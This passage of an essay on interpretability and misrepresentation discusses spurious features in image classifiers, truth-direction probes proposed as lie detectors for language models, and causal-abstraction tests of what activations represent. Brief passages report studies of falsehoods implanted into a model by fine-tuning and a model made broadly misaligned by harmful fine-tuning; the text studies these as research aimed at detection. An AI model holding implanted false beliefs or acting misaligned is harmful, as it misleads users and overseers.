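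This took one person about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes. One of the spurious features for hummingbirds was a bird feeder. About 15 percent of the training pictures of hummingbirds showed a feeder, and another 15 percent showed part of one. Neuhaus and colleagues collected photographs that showed feeders but no hummingbirds, and that four different classifiers all labelled "hummingbird". Some showed bees on a feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

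Neuhaus and colleagues call this a *spurious class extension*. If *C* is the set of pictures that show hummingbirds and *S* is the set that show feeders, the classifier predicts "hummingbird" on *C* ∪ *S* when it should do so only on *C*. Since ∪ means "or", *C* ∪ *S* is a disjunctive content. It counts as an extension only because ImageNet's labels already define *C* as the correct category. A proponent of the crude causal theory would say that the classifier's category was *C* ∪ *S* all along, and that the classifier was right about the feeders.

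To measure how much classifiers depend on these features, Neuhaus and colleagues chose 100 of them and collected 75 photographs of each without the class object. For hummingbirds, the score is the chance that a classifier gives a higher hummingbird probability to a random picture of a hummingbird than to a random picture of a feeder alone. They averaged this score over the 100 classes, and a perfect score is 1. One large network, ConvNeXt-L, scored 0.803 when trained on the usual 1,000 classes, and 0.910 when first trained on a bigger version of ImageNet in which feeders have their own class. They included only photographs that at least two of four classifiers had got wrong, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a feeder would fool a classifier in ordinary use.

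In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) took the five neurons that contributed most to each of 232 classes and had five online workers judge each of the 1,160 class-neuron pairs. A neuron was *core* for a class if it responded to something that is always part of the object, and *spurious* if it responded to something that tends to accompany the object. The workers judged 1,000 pairs core and 160 spurious.

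Singla and Feizi then added noise to the parts of the pictures that activated these neurons. A standard network recognised drakes, or male ducks, with 95.4 percent accuracy. Noise over any of the spurious regions, such as the water, reduced that accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise over any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, reduced it by at most 4.6 points.

In a follow-up covering all 1,000 classes, *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) counted 4,370 core class-neuron pairs and 630 spurious ones. One neuron, which seems to respond to mountains, was spurious for Alpine ibexes, marmots and skis but core for mountains, valleys and volcanoes. Whether a neuron is spurious therefore depends on the class.

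Suppose the mountain neuron fires for a photograph of a bare mountain and the network labels the picture "Alpine ibex". If the neuron means "mountain", its firing is correct. The problem is then in the weight connecting it to the ibex score, and only that score could be a misrepresentation. Likewise, a neuron that responded to copyright tags would fire correctly for the tagged car, even if the classifier's horse score was wrong.

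### What training rewarded

The case for including night cows in the content is weak because, unlike the tag, they never helped the network produce a correct label. In a variant of the invented detector from the discussion of learning periods, an input for tags replaces the input for horns, and all the weights start at 0.

1. The detector receives a picture of a horse with a tag, labelled 1 for "horse". It gives a probability of 0.50. With a step size of 1, the outline weight, the tag weight and the constant *b* all go up by 0.50.
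2. It receives an empty field with no tag, labelled 0. The score is 0.50, which gives a probability of 0.62, so *b* drops to −0.12.
3. A horse without a tag now has a score of 0.50 − 0.12 = 0.38, and a probability of 0.59. A car with a tag has exactly the same score, and the detector fires for both.

Unlike the weight for horns, the tag weight went up by as much as the outline weight, because the tag and the horse appeared together in a picture labelled "horse". Later pictures of horses without tags would raise only the outline weight, but the outline still might not end up mattering more. In the PASCAL classifier, the tag became a stronger sign of a horse than the horse itself.

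Whether the feature's firing on the tagged car is an error depends on the standard of correctness, and some standards don't settle the question. If tags appeared only on horses in training, "horse" and "horse or tag" are true of exactly the same training pictures. They must therefore have the same precision, recall and mutual information, so neither probability nor Dretske's learning period can determine which one the feature represents.

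A standard based on selected function does better, because it can consider why responding to the tag reduced the loss. It did so because people had labelled the tagged pictures "horse" after seeing horses in them. Those people would have labelled a tagged car "car", and training the detector on such a picture would have moved the tag weight from 0.50 to −0.09. So the tag was useful only as a sign of a horse, which favours "horse" as the content and makes the firing on the tagged car an error. Millikan would probably accept this argument. On Neander's account, the system's function could be to respond to the tag, and then the firing would be correct.

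The argument for "horse" is weakest where it appeals to a picture that was not in the training set. One could answer that the annotators' way of labelling was a real part of the training process. But that answer is open to something close to Fodor's complaint about Dretske, that the teacher's intentions determine the content.

Some spurious features are easier to judge. Neuhaus and colleagues found that classifiers label fountains as fireboats, because water jets appear in pictures of both but more often in pictures of fireboats. Here the training set did contain counterexamples. Training rewarded the response to jets more often on fireboats, but the loss went up each time the network predicted "fireboat" from a jet in a picture of a fountain. This is a good reason to count "fireboat" as false of a fountain, whatever one thinks about hypothetical pictures.

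If content depends on use, we have to look at what happens after the classifier produces its label. Someone who searches an archive for horses and gets a sports car has been given a wrong answer. One reader of *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* suggested a test that doesn't need an outside user. On this test, a "horse" firing is a mistake if and only if it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a flashlight would reveal. The test can't be used to decide whether a classifier that outputs only a label has made a mistake, because such a classifier makes no further predictions. It could be used on the noise-removing network if that network added hooves to a car.

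Buckner's standard doesn't cover classifiers trained on human labels. If it did, more horse photographs from the same source would strengthen the response to tags, and photographs of tagged cars would weaken it. In the ImageNet results, further data did help, but the networks with the larger training set still depended heavily on flags to recognise flagpoles and on shopfronts to recognise bookshops. For Egan, whether the firing is an error depends on the interpreter's purpose, as it did with the night cow.

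### Does a probe for "true" detect truth?

Researchers face a similar problem when they look for a direction that means "true" in a language model. They run true and false sentences through the model, record the activations at the end of each sentence, and train a probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe works on new sentences, they might use it as a lie detector. But true sentences usually have other things in common. People believe them, textbooks contain them, and they are often more likely to be written than false ones.

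In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an existing probe of this kind for LLaMA 30b, a language model from Meta. They trained it on sentences about animals, cities, companies and other topics, and it was 81 to 83 percent accurate on sentences about science, depending on the layer. On negated versions of such sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy was 37 to 41 percent, worse than guessing. Adding the original science sentences and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science sentences to only 53 to 60 percent. The probe had apparently learned a feature whose correlation with truth reverses when a sentence is negated.

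Levinstein and Herrmann list other contents that would have fitted the original data, including "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks". They compare the problem to that of a classifier trained only on cows on grass and camels on sand, which therefore labels a cow on sand a camel. They argue that truth is harder to isolate because researchers can only label sentences whose truth they are sure of. These are mostly sentences that everyone accepts, so researchers cannot use them to separate what is true from what people believe.

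One method avoids labels by searching for a direction that gives a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. However, logical consistency doesn't single out truth either. For any sentence *x* and any property *P* of sentences, such as being commonly believed,

Pr(*x* and *P*) + Pr(not *x*, or not *P*) = 1.

A probe for "true and commonly believed" could therefore be as consistent as a probe for "true". When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b, the probes were between 50 and 57 percent accurate and had usually learned to detect whether a sentence contained a negation.

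One can separate the rival contents with sentences on which they disagree:

| Sentence | True? | Likely last word? | Widely believed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in Peru | Yes | No | Yes |
| Humans have only five senses | No | Yes | Yes |

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used sentences like the first three. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a sentence's truth and its probability was +0.85 for sentences that place a city in a country, and −0.63 for their negations, because "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". They also trained probes on text that was neither true nor false and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did worse than chance on some of the datasets where truth and likelihood diverge. Probes for the larger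 LLaMA-2 models, trained only on number comparisons, classified statements about Spanish translations as true or false with over 95 percent accuracy. So the direction does not seem to represent only "likely to be written".

Marks and Tegmark's interventions were less decisive. They added the truth direction to the activations for false translations and measured how far the model's answer moved towards "TRUE", where 0 meant no effect and 1 meant the model was as confident as it was with true statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, a direction derived from sentences about cities and their negations scored 0.85, but one derived from the likely and unlikely text still scored 0.70. They suggest this may be because truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 in the translations. They also say they cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable", since they used only uncontroversial sentences.

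For the fourth kind of sentence, such as "Humans have only five senses", a firing is an error if the direction means "true" and correct if it means "widely believed". Levinstein and Herrmann found a similar sentence, listing five senses, among the training sentences labelled true, and noted that it was not clearly true. A label like that trains the probe to follow belief. It would help to test the direction on misconceptions that the model can correct when asked about them in other words. If the direction doesn't fire for these, that favours "true". If it does fire, it could be a direction that means "true" firing in error or one that means "widely believed" firing correctly.

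*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests how training could produce such a direction. It describes a small model trained on text in which true statements occurred near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and then learned to separate true from false, because this helped it predict what came next. The paper reports a similar pattern in full-sized language models. If the direction's function is to help prediction in this way, then perhaps it should fire on a popular misconception that usually appears in otherwise accurate text. That would be a reason to take its content to be something like "statement of the kind found in reliable text".

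*Believe It or Not* (2025) tested falsehoods that researchers had implanted in a model by fine-tuning or put in its prompt. In multiple-choice questions, truth probes largely classified both kinds of falsehood as true, though less strongly in chats. Encouraging the model to scrutinise its beliefs weakened the effect of prompting more than the effect of fine-tuning. Since the falsehoods were artificial, "widely believed by people" is a poor description of what the probes detected. The probes may have tracked what the model had learned or been told, in which case the direction could mean "true" and be wrong because the model's information was wrong.

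*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) adds sentences that are neither true nor false, or that the model could not have learned about. A good probe should abstain on these, and one that confidently classifies them may be picking up a spurious correlation. This test can expose a bad probe, but passing it wouldn't rule out that the probe tracks what is widely believed rather than what is true, because people don't have settled beliefs about such sentences either.

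A more direct test uses claims that people once believed. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had language models play Darwin and 14 other historical characters. They wrote false statements that each character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and false ones on the same topics that the character would have rejected. They scaled the probe's scores so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

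After fine-tuning to play a character, Llama 3.3 70B gave in-character answers to 98 percent of questions about its identity. Yet the probe's average score for falsehoods the character would have accepted rose by only 0.05, to 0.43. This is evidence against reading the direction as "what the current speaker believes". But those falsehoods must have scored about 0.38 before fine-tuning, well above the average false statement. The probe's scores may partly depend on how often people have asserted a claim, although unfamiliar vocabulary could also have affected them.

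The direction can move much more under other kinds of training. In a model that fine-tuning on harmful examples had made broadly misaligned, the score for false statements denying or endorsing historical atrocities rose by 0.28. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood. The evidence is good enough to reject some simple alternatives to "true", but not yet to rule out every mixture of truth and wide acceptance.

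### Removing gender from a profession classifier

If a network gets better at its task when a researcher removes a feature, that does not necessarily show that the feature was an error. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested SHIFT, a method that improves networks in this way. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using a small language model's activations on short biographies. In the training set, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly.

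SHIFT works in four steps:

1. Use sparse autoencoders to break the language model's activations into features.
2. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's output *m* on an input *x*. For a feature *a*, this is *m*(*x* with *a* set to 0) − *m*(*x*).
3. Have a person look at what activates the most influential features and decide which ones are irrelevant to profession.
4. Set those features to 0. The researcher can then retrain the classifier on the same biographies without them.

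Marks and colleagues tested the results on a balanced set, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50 percent is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
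| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier had mostly learned to sort people by gender. SHIFT and retraining used no balanced data, yet made it as accurate overall as a classifier trained on balanced data. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a later method matched these results with fewer features and much less computing time.

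The improvement doesn't show that the removed features misrepresented anything. A feature that fires on "she" and "her" in a biography of a female professor is probably detecting what it always detects. If the task had been to predict gender, the same procedure could have removed features for hospitals and universities, and the classifier would have improved at that task. It would be odd to conclude that the hospital features had misrepresented hospitals. As Marks and colleagues say, unintended signals are a problem because they are unintended, rather than because they predict too little.

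The original classifier's output is harder to judge. When it labels a female professor "nurse", it clearly fails at the task Marks and colleagues set it. But its training gives even less reason to interpret the output as "nurse" than the horse classifier's training gave to interpret its output as "horse". Four-fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, so the tag alone could not account for the labels, whereas gender accounted for every label in the biographies. "Nurse" and "woman" were true of the same people, so nothing in the training set made one a better description of the output than the other. One could again appeal to how an annotator would have labelled a female professor, but here that would be the only basis for choosing "nurse" over "woman".

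### The designer's purpose and the network's content

Marks and colleagues wanted a profession classifier whether they trained on balanced or unbalanced biographies. If their purpose determines what the outputs mean, both classifiers' outputs mean "professor" or "nurse", and the one trained on unbalanced biographies is wrong much more often. If training or use determines the meaning, the two classifiers' outputs may mean different things, even though the purpose was the same. The second view seems to explain their behavior better, since it predicts that the classifier trained on unbalanced biographies will keep sorting people by gender.

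A network can therefore fail its designer without misrepresenting anything, as happened with the gender features, and it can also misrepresent something while doing what its designer wanted. For example, an engineer might set a burglar alarm's threshold low, preferring a few false alarms to a missed burglar. If a direction that means "person" in the alarm's network then fires for a cat, the firing is false, but the alarm is working as intended.

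The distinction also affects what we can conclude from a repair. Neuhaus and colleagues developed a fix for spurious features that stops the feeder direction from adding to the hummingbird score and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Applied to all the spurious features they found in one network, it raised the average score on their test photographs from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.6 points. The fix changes what the network does with the feeder direction but not what makes that direction fire, so it works just as well if the direction correctly represented feeders all along.

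## Testing for error by correcting the activation

A researcher can change an activation to what it should have been and see whether the network's output improves. The repair for bird feeders instead changed what the network does with the activation. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* uses the idea of correcting the activation to give a testable definition of misrepresentation.

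### Harding's three criteria

Harding considers a network that performs a task, which consists of a set of inputs *D* and a measure of how good each output is. For an input *s*, the earlier layers produce an activation vector *h*(*s*), and the downstream system turns it into an output. The activations for all the inputs together form a pattern, *h*(*D*). On Harding's account, this pattern represents a property *Z*, such as a word's part of speech, if it meets three criteria:

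1. *Information*: the pattern carries information about *Z*.
2. *Use*: the network uses this information to perform the task.
3. *Misrepresentation*: an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent *Z* for some input.

She takes the criteria from philosophers, including Shea, and offers them as parts that different theories of content could share. The first two help explain why a network succeeds at its task, and the third helps explain why it fails.

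She tests for information with a probe. The mutual information between the property and the activations is

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

where *H* is uncertainty, as before, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is what remains on average once one knows the activation. A probe's expected loss can never be lower than *H*(*Z* | *h*). If half the words are nouns and half are verbs, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits. Harding calls a probe *successful* if its average loss on new inputs is below a chosen threshold. The pattern meets the first criterion if a successful probe exists.

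Use is harder to test because the downstream system has no step at which it outputs "noun" or "verb". Harding therefore substitutes successful probes for the downstream system. Each probe must decode the activation in a way that the downstream system plausibly could. As rough constraints, she suggests that the probe should be linear and that no smaller probe of the same kind should perform as well.

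An intervention *a* replaces the activation *h*(*s*) with *a*(*h*(*s*)). Harding defines three conditions that it might meet, using the probabilities *g*<sub>Z</sub>(*h*(*s*)) that a stand-in for *Z* gives to the possible labels. The *ablate condition* requires every stand-in to become less certain about *Z*:

*H*(*g*<sub>Z</sub>(*a*(*h*(*s*)))) > *H*(*g*<sub>Z</sub>(*h*(*s*)))

The *control condition* requires the stand-ins for another property *Y* to give almost the same probabilities as before:

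*D*<sub>KL</sub>(*g*<sub>Y</sub>(*h*(*s*)) ‖ *g*<sub>Y</sub>(*a*(*h*(*s*)))) ≈ 0

The *modify condition* requires every stand-in for *Z* to move closer to some chosen set of probabilities *q*:

*D*<sub>KL</sub>(*q* ‖ *g*<sub>Z</sub>(*a*(*h*(*s*)))) < *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*q* ‖ *g*<sub>Z</sub>(*h*(*s*)))

*D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same:

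*D*<sub>KL</sub>(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*z*) log<sub>2</sub> [*p*(*z*)/*q*(*z*)]

If *p* gives the true label a probability of 1, the formula reduces to −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability that *q* gives to that label.

An *ablate intervention* meets the ablate condition for *Z* and the control condition for every other property. If it makes the output worse in the expected way, the network was using the information about *Z*. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99 percent of the time and "are" 1 percent. If the researcher removes the information about whether the subject is singular, the model should produce each word about 50 percent of the time. A switch from "is" to "was" would not be evidence that the model used this information, even if it made the model do worse.

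A *correct intervention* meets the modify condition with the true label as its target and the control condition for every other property. On Harding's definition, an activation misrepresents *Z* if and only if a correct intervention improves the output in the expected way.

### "John danced waltzes across the room"

Harding imagines a BERT model trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical that wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suspects that BERT has represented "waltzes" as a verb. The invented figures below show what a stand-in might give for this word before and after two interventions.

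| Activation | Noun | Verb | Uncertainty (bits) | Divergence from the truth (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 90% | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| After removing the information | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After correcting it | 95% | 5% | 0.29 | 0.07 |

The researcher must also check that nothing else has changed. For example, if a stand-in gave a 95 percent probability that "danced" is a verb and now gives 94 percent, it has changed by only about 0.001 bits. If BERT then gives a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, its activation had misrepresented "waltzes". If the probability stays the same or falls, the researcher's explanation was wrong, at least for that part of the network.

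The middle row also meets the modify condition, since 1.00 is less than 3.32, so under the definition, removing a confident mistake counts as correcting it. Pushing the activation well past 50 percent is therefore a better test, because it checks whether the right label would have helped and not just whether the wrong one did harm. Trying the same push on ungrammatical sentences would also help, because if BERT began to accept those too, the push would only have made it more lenient.

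Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, corrected activations in a working language model long before anyone had written down these definitions. The model was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a running state forward. They tested whether it preferred the correct verb form when other words separated the subject from the verb. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model slightly preferred "suggest" to the correct "suggests".

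Giulianelli and colleagues trained probes to predict from the model's state whether the verb should be singular or plural. They then stopped the model just after the subject, changed its state slightly to bring the probes' predictions closer to the right answer, and let it continue. For the sentence about the official estimate, the model's score for "suggests" changed from −5.75 to −5.69 and its score for "suggest" from −5.70 to −6.44. A higher score means a more likely word, so the right verb was now the more likely of the two. The scores for the words between the subject and the verb hardly changed.

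Accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 percent on ordinary sentences, and from 70.7 to 75.6 percent on nonsense versions of them. There were only 41 ordinary sentences, so the first increase is three more correct answers. The nonsense sentences are better evidence because there were 369 of them, and the number correct rose from 261 to 279. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) counts the improvement as evidence that such a model can misrepresent a grammatical feature.

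The improvement alone doesn't show that the activation was wrong, because a push towards "singular" could help even if the activation was already right, by offsetting the effect of a misleading plural noun later in the sentence. But Giulianelli and colleagues also found that their probes did worse on sentences where the model chose the wrong verb. In the best component, the probes averaged 65 percent accuracy on those sentences and 91 percent on the others. Part of this gap was already present at the subject, before any misleading noun, so at least some of the errors probably began with a wrong activation.

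Other errors arise later in the network's processing. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) studied a network that restored missing word endings in Basque. It found that the network's state largely contained the information for the right ending even when the network predicted a wrong one. A wrong output is therefore poor evidence of a misrepresentation unless one has also examined the activation.

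Giulianelli and colleagues checked that their intervention left the model's other predictions much as they were, but not that it left other grammatical properties alone. Harding points out that nothing in this method prevents it from disturbing them. She suggests building the control condition into the correction, by minimising

*L* = *L*<sub>CE</sub>(*p*<sub>Z</sub>(*s*), *g*<sub>Z</sub>(*h*<sup>(k)</sup>(*s*))) + Σ λ<sub>Y</sub> *L*<sub>CE</sub>(*g*<sub>Y</sub>(*h*<sup>(0)</sup>(*s*)), *g*<sub>Y</sub>(*h*<sup>(k)</sup>(*s*)))

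where *L*<sub>CE</sub> is the probe's loss, *h*<sup>(0)</sup> is the original activation and *h*<sup>(k)</sup> is the activation after *k* small changes. The first term pulls the activation towards the true label *p*<sub>Z</sub>(*s*). The others penalise any change in what the probes for other properties give, and each λ<sub>Y</sub> sets how much property *Y* matters.

A common shortcut is to copy in the activation from another input. To correct the activation for a picture of a cow at night, for example, a researcher might use the activation from a picture of the same cow by day. Harding objects that this assumes what the test should show, because the researcher would already have to know that the daytime activation is correct and that it represents everything else in the picture as the original activation did.

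Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use such copying for a different version of the third criterion. They ask whether copying information about a property into an activation that lacks it makes the model more likely to mistake the input for one with that property. This test is easier to pass, and passing it shows that a researcher can put a false "horse" into a network, but not whether a firing is ever false without interference.

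### The test needs a property and a task

Suppose the noise-removing network draws a mane on the night cow. If the candidate property is "horse", the true label is "no". Lowering the activation brings the stand-ins closer to "no" and removes the mane, so the activation misrepresented the cow. But if the candidate is "horse or cow at night", the true label is "yes", which the stand-ins already give. Raising the activation would only make the mane more prominent, so under this candidate the activation did not misrepresent the cow.

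The test's result depends just as much on the task. In the network that counts large farm animals, lowering the activation would make the count wrong, so the test would find no misrepresentation, even with the same activation and "horse" as the candidate.

Harding acknowledges both assumptions. She stipulates the task so that her test doesn't depend on whether networks have meanings of their own, and she says that her criteria do little to determine which of several contents an activation has. In terms of the earlier comparison, her standard of correctness comes from use, and the measure of good outputs supplies the part of the standard that use alone doesn't determine.

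The control condition is harder to satisfy. "Horse or cow at night" is also a property, so a correction for "horse" should leave the stand-ins for "horse or cow at night" unchanged. For a cow at night, the correction must move the "horse" stand-ins to "no" while the "horse or cow at night" stand-ins stay at "yes". This is possible if the activation vector also encodes something that distinguishes night cows from horses, such as horns. Otherwise, both sets of stand-ins depend on the same number, and no intervention can move one without the other.

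Harding responds that when two properties go together in the training data and a researcher can't control for one while changing the other, it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which of them the activations represent. For less extreme cases, she suggests controlling only for properties that appear in some plausible explanation of the network's behaviour, comparing the side effects with those of random changes of the same size, and using inputs that have only one of the two properties. But excluding "horse or cow at night" from the controls because it seems contrived would assume that the activations don't represent it.

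### The same-or-different circuit and its rival

One might settle an activation's content by working out the whole algorithm that the network follows. The activation would then get its content from its place in that algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, develop this idea with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, which they are if both contain matching objects or neither does. A pair of squares is like a pair of circles, and a square with a circle is like a star with a triangle.

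A simple circuit solves the task. It has four inputs, *A*<sub>1</sub> to *A*<sub>4</sub>, and three further variables:

*B*<sub>1</sub> = 1 if *A*<sub>1</sub> = *A*<sub>2</sub>, and 0 otherwise

*B*<sub>2</sub> = 1 if *A*<sub>3</sub> = *A*<sub>4</sub>, and 0 otherwise

*C* = 1 if *B*<sub>1</sub> = *B*<sub>2</sub>, and 0 otherwise

Here *B*<sub>2</sub> plausibly means "the second pair match". It carries that information, the circuit uses it to get the answer, and it can be wrong. If a researcher sets *B*<sub>2</sub> to 0 when the second pair match, the circuit gives the wrong answer.

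*Causal abstraction* is a relation between a circuit like this and a more detailed system, such as a neural network. One assigns a group of neurons to each variable in the circuit, with a rule for translating the neurons' values into the variable's. The circuit is an abstraction of the network if

τ(Run(*L*<sub>i</sub>)) = Run(*H*<sub>ω(i)</sub>)

for every intervention *i* that has a counterpart ω(*i*) in the circuit. *L*<sub>i</sub> is the network after the intervention, *H*<sub>ω(i)</sub> is the circuit after its counterpart, and τ translates the network's state into the circuit's. In other words, changing the network and then translating gives the same result as translating and then changing the circuit.

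One common intervention copies the activations of the neurons for *B*<sub>2</sub> from the network's run on one input into its run on another. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a hand-built network for three shapes, and code confirms that it agrees with the circuit on all 81 inputs and on every such swap. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), Geiger and colleagues examined a network that had learned the task from examples. They report that no groups of neurons lined up with the circuit, but directions in activation space did.

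Suppose the circuit fits the network perfectly except for one pair of objects. The objects don't match, but they put the later layers into the state that a matching pair normally would, and the network gives the wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues think it natural to say that the network misrepresented the pair as matching. But they point out that another circuit fits the network perfectly. It replaces *B*<sub>2</sub> with a variable *B*<sub>2</sub>\* that behaves in the same way except that it is also 1 for this pair. They concede that, on their own theory, the network strictly speaking implements the new circuit and not the original.

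This is the disjunction problem, because *B*<sub>2</sub>\* means "the second pair match, or are this particular pair", just as "horse" came to mean "horse or cow at night". A network with fixed weights repeats its mistakes, so we can build any of them into the algorithm. The enlarged algorithm will always fit at least as well as the one that counts them as mistakes. Geiger and colleagues conclude that intermediate states can misrepresent only if we sometimes prefer a less accurate abstraction.

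In practice, people accept algorithms that describe the network less accurately. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says that work on large models aims for approximate abstraction, meaning an algorithm close enough to the network's causal structure to explain what the network does. An algorithm can be scored by the share of swaps on which it agrees with the network. A threshold of 99 percent allows the original circuit to pass, but it doesn't explain why the remaining 1 percent are errors, because the rival scores 100 percent. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the right level of precision depends on what the interpreter wants to do with the explanation. If so, the number of errors in a network would also depend on the interpreter's purpose.

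A cleverer translation between network and circuit won't help either. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, every network implements every algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. One assumption is that the network produces the algorithm's outputs, so for a network that makes a mistake, the theorem covers only algorithms that make the same mistake.

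Geiger and colleagues give two reasons that might justify preferring the original circuit. First, it is simpler than its rival, and simpler algorithms may better predict what a network will do next. Second, the larger system might treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, so that the original circuit describes what the network is moving towards. They cite Buckner's theory for the second reason.

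The original circuit's simplicity doesn't make the network's answer an error, though it seems a good reason to call it one when the exception is a single odd pair. Before anyone has found the exception, the original circuit is clearly the better hypothesis, since nobody can list mistakes they haven't seen. Once someone has found it, the rival predicts everything the original does and the exception as well. The original is then easier to remember and use, which benefits the researcher.

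### A network worked by hand

Geiger and colleagues illustrate causal abstraction with a network small enough to calculate on paper. It takes four numbers, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>4</sub>, and should answer "yes" if the pairs are alike. Here *p* is the absolute difference between the first two numbers, and *q* is the absolute difference between the last two.

1. The first hidden layer has four neurons. They compute *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>3</sub> − *x*<sub>4</sub> and *x*<sub>4</sub> − *x*<sub>3</sub>, and set negative results to 0. The first two neurons therefore add up to *p* and the last two to *q*.
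2. The second hidden layer computes *p* − *q* and *q* − *p*, again with negative results set to 0, and also passes on *p* and *q*.
3. The output neuron adds these four values after multiplying them by the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99. If the total is 0 or less, the answer is "yes".

The total is therefore

*y* = |*p* − *q*| − 0.99*p* − 0.99*q*

At least one copy of the paper shows the last two weights as 0.99, without the minus signs. The network can't work with those weights. If the members of each pair differed by 1, the total would be 1.98 and the answer would be "no", although the pairs are alike. The formula in *Causal Abstraction*, from which Geiger and colleagues simplified the network, subtracts both terms, which confirms the minus signs.

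If every input is 0 or 1, as in the circuit, so are *p* and *q*, and the network is always right. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* uses a version of the task with inputs that can take any value in a range, where two objects match only if their numbers are exactly equal. By that standard the small network makes mistakes. The following analysis of them is not in any of these papers.

When *p* is larger than *q*, the total is

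*y* = *p* − *q* − 0.99*p* − 0.99*q* = 0.01*p* − 1.99*q*

which is positive whenever *q* is less than *p*/199. If the second pair differ by less than 1/199 of the first pair's difference, the network therefore gives the answer it would give if they matched.

| First pair | Second pair | *p* | *q* | *y* | Network's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | Yes | Yes |
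| 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | No | No |
| 1 and 0 | 0.504 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.00204 | No | Yes |
| 1 and 0 | 0.51 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 | −0.0099 | Yes | Yes |

The same thing happens if the first pair has the tiny difference. With four inputs chosen at random between 0 and 1, the network makes a mistake about once in 150 times, so a test of 100 random sets of inputs has about an even chance of finding no mistakes. Moving the weights closer to −1 makes the mistakes rarer, but at exactly −1 the total is never positive, and the network answers "yes" to everything.

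In the third row, the answer is wrong, but it isn't obvious that any activation is wrong. The neurons for the second pair hold 0.004 and 0, so the first hidden layer encodes the difference. Geiger and colleagues' translation rule sets *B*<sub>2</sub> to "match" only when these two neurons are equal. By that rule, *B*<sub>2</sub> correctly represents the pair as not matching, and the error arises in the later layers. This would be misuse in Baker and colleagues' sense.

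Harding's test can give the opposite result. Raising the 0.004 to 0.01 changes the output to "yes", which is right. Whether this counts as a correction depends on the stand-in. A stand-in that checks whether the two neurons are exactly equal already gives "don't match" with certainty, so no change could bring it closer to the truth, and by this check the activation did not misrepresent the pair. But a linear probe can't check for exact equality. It might instead convert 1,000*q* − 5 into a probability that the pair don't match, using the same function as the invented horse detector. This probability is 27 percent before the change and more than 99 percent after it, so by this probe the activation did misrepresent the pair, and the change corrected it.

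The linear probe is closer to what the later layers do with tiny differences, which counts in its favour. But the change also fails the control condition if one of the other properties is how much the second pair differ, because it raises the recorded difference from 0.004, which was correct, to 0.01. No intervention on these neurons could turn "match" into "don't match" for the later layers without changing the recorded size of the difference. It may therefore be indeterminate, as Harding allows, whether the neurons represent matching or the size of a difference.

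The second reading leads to a rival algorithm under which the network makes no mistakes. The network answers "yes" to an input exactly when neither difference is more than 199 times the other. This rule contains no "or" and no list of exceptions. Simplicity and predictive accuracy were supposed to be reasons to prefer the original circuit, but the rival is hardly more complicated and better predicts this network's answers to new inputs.

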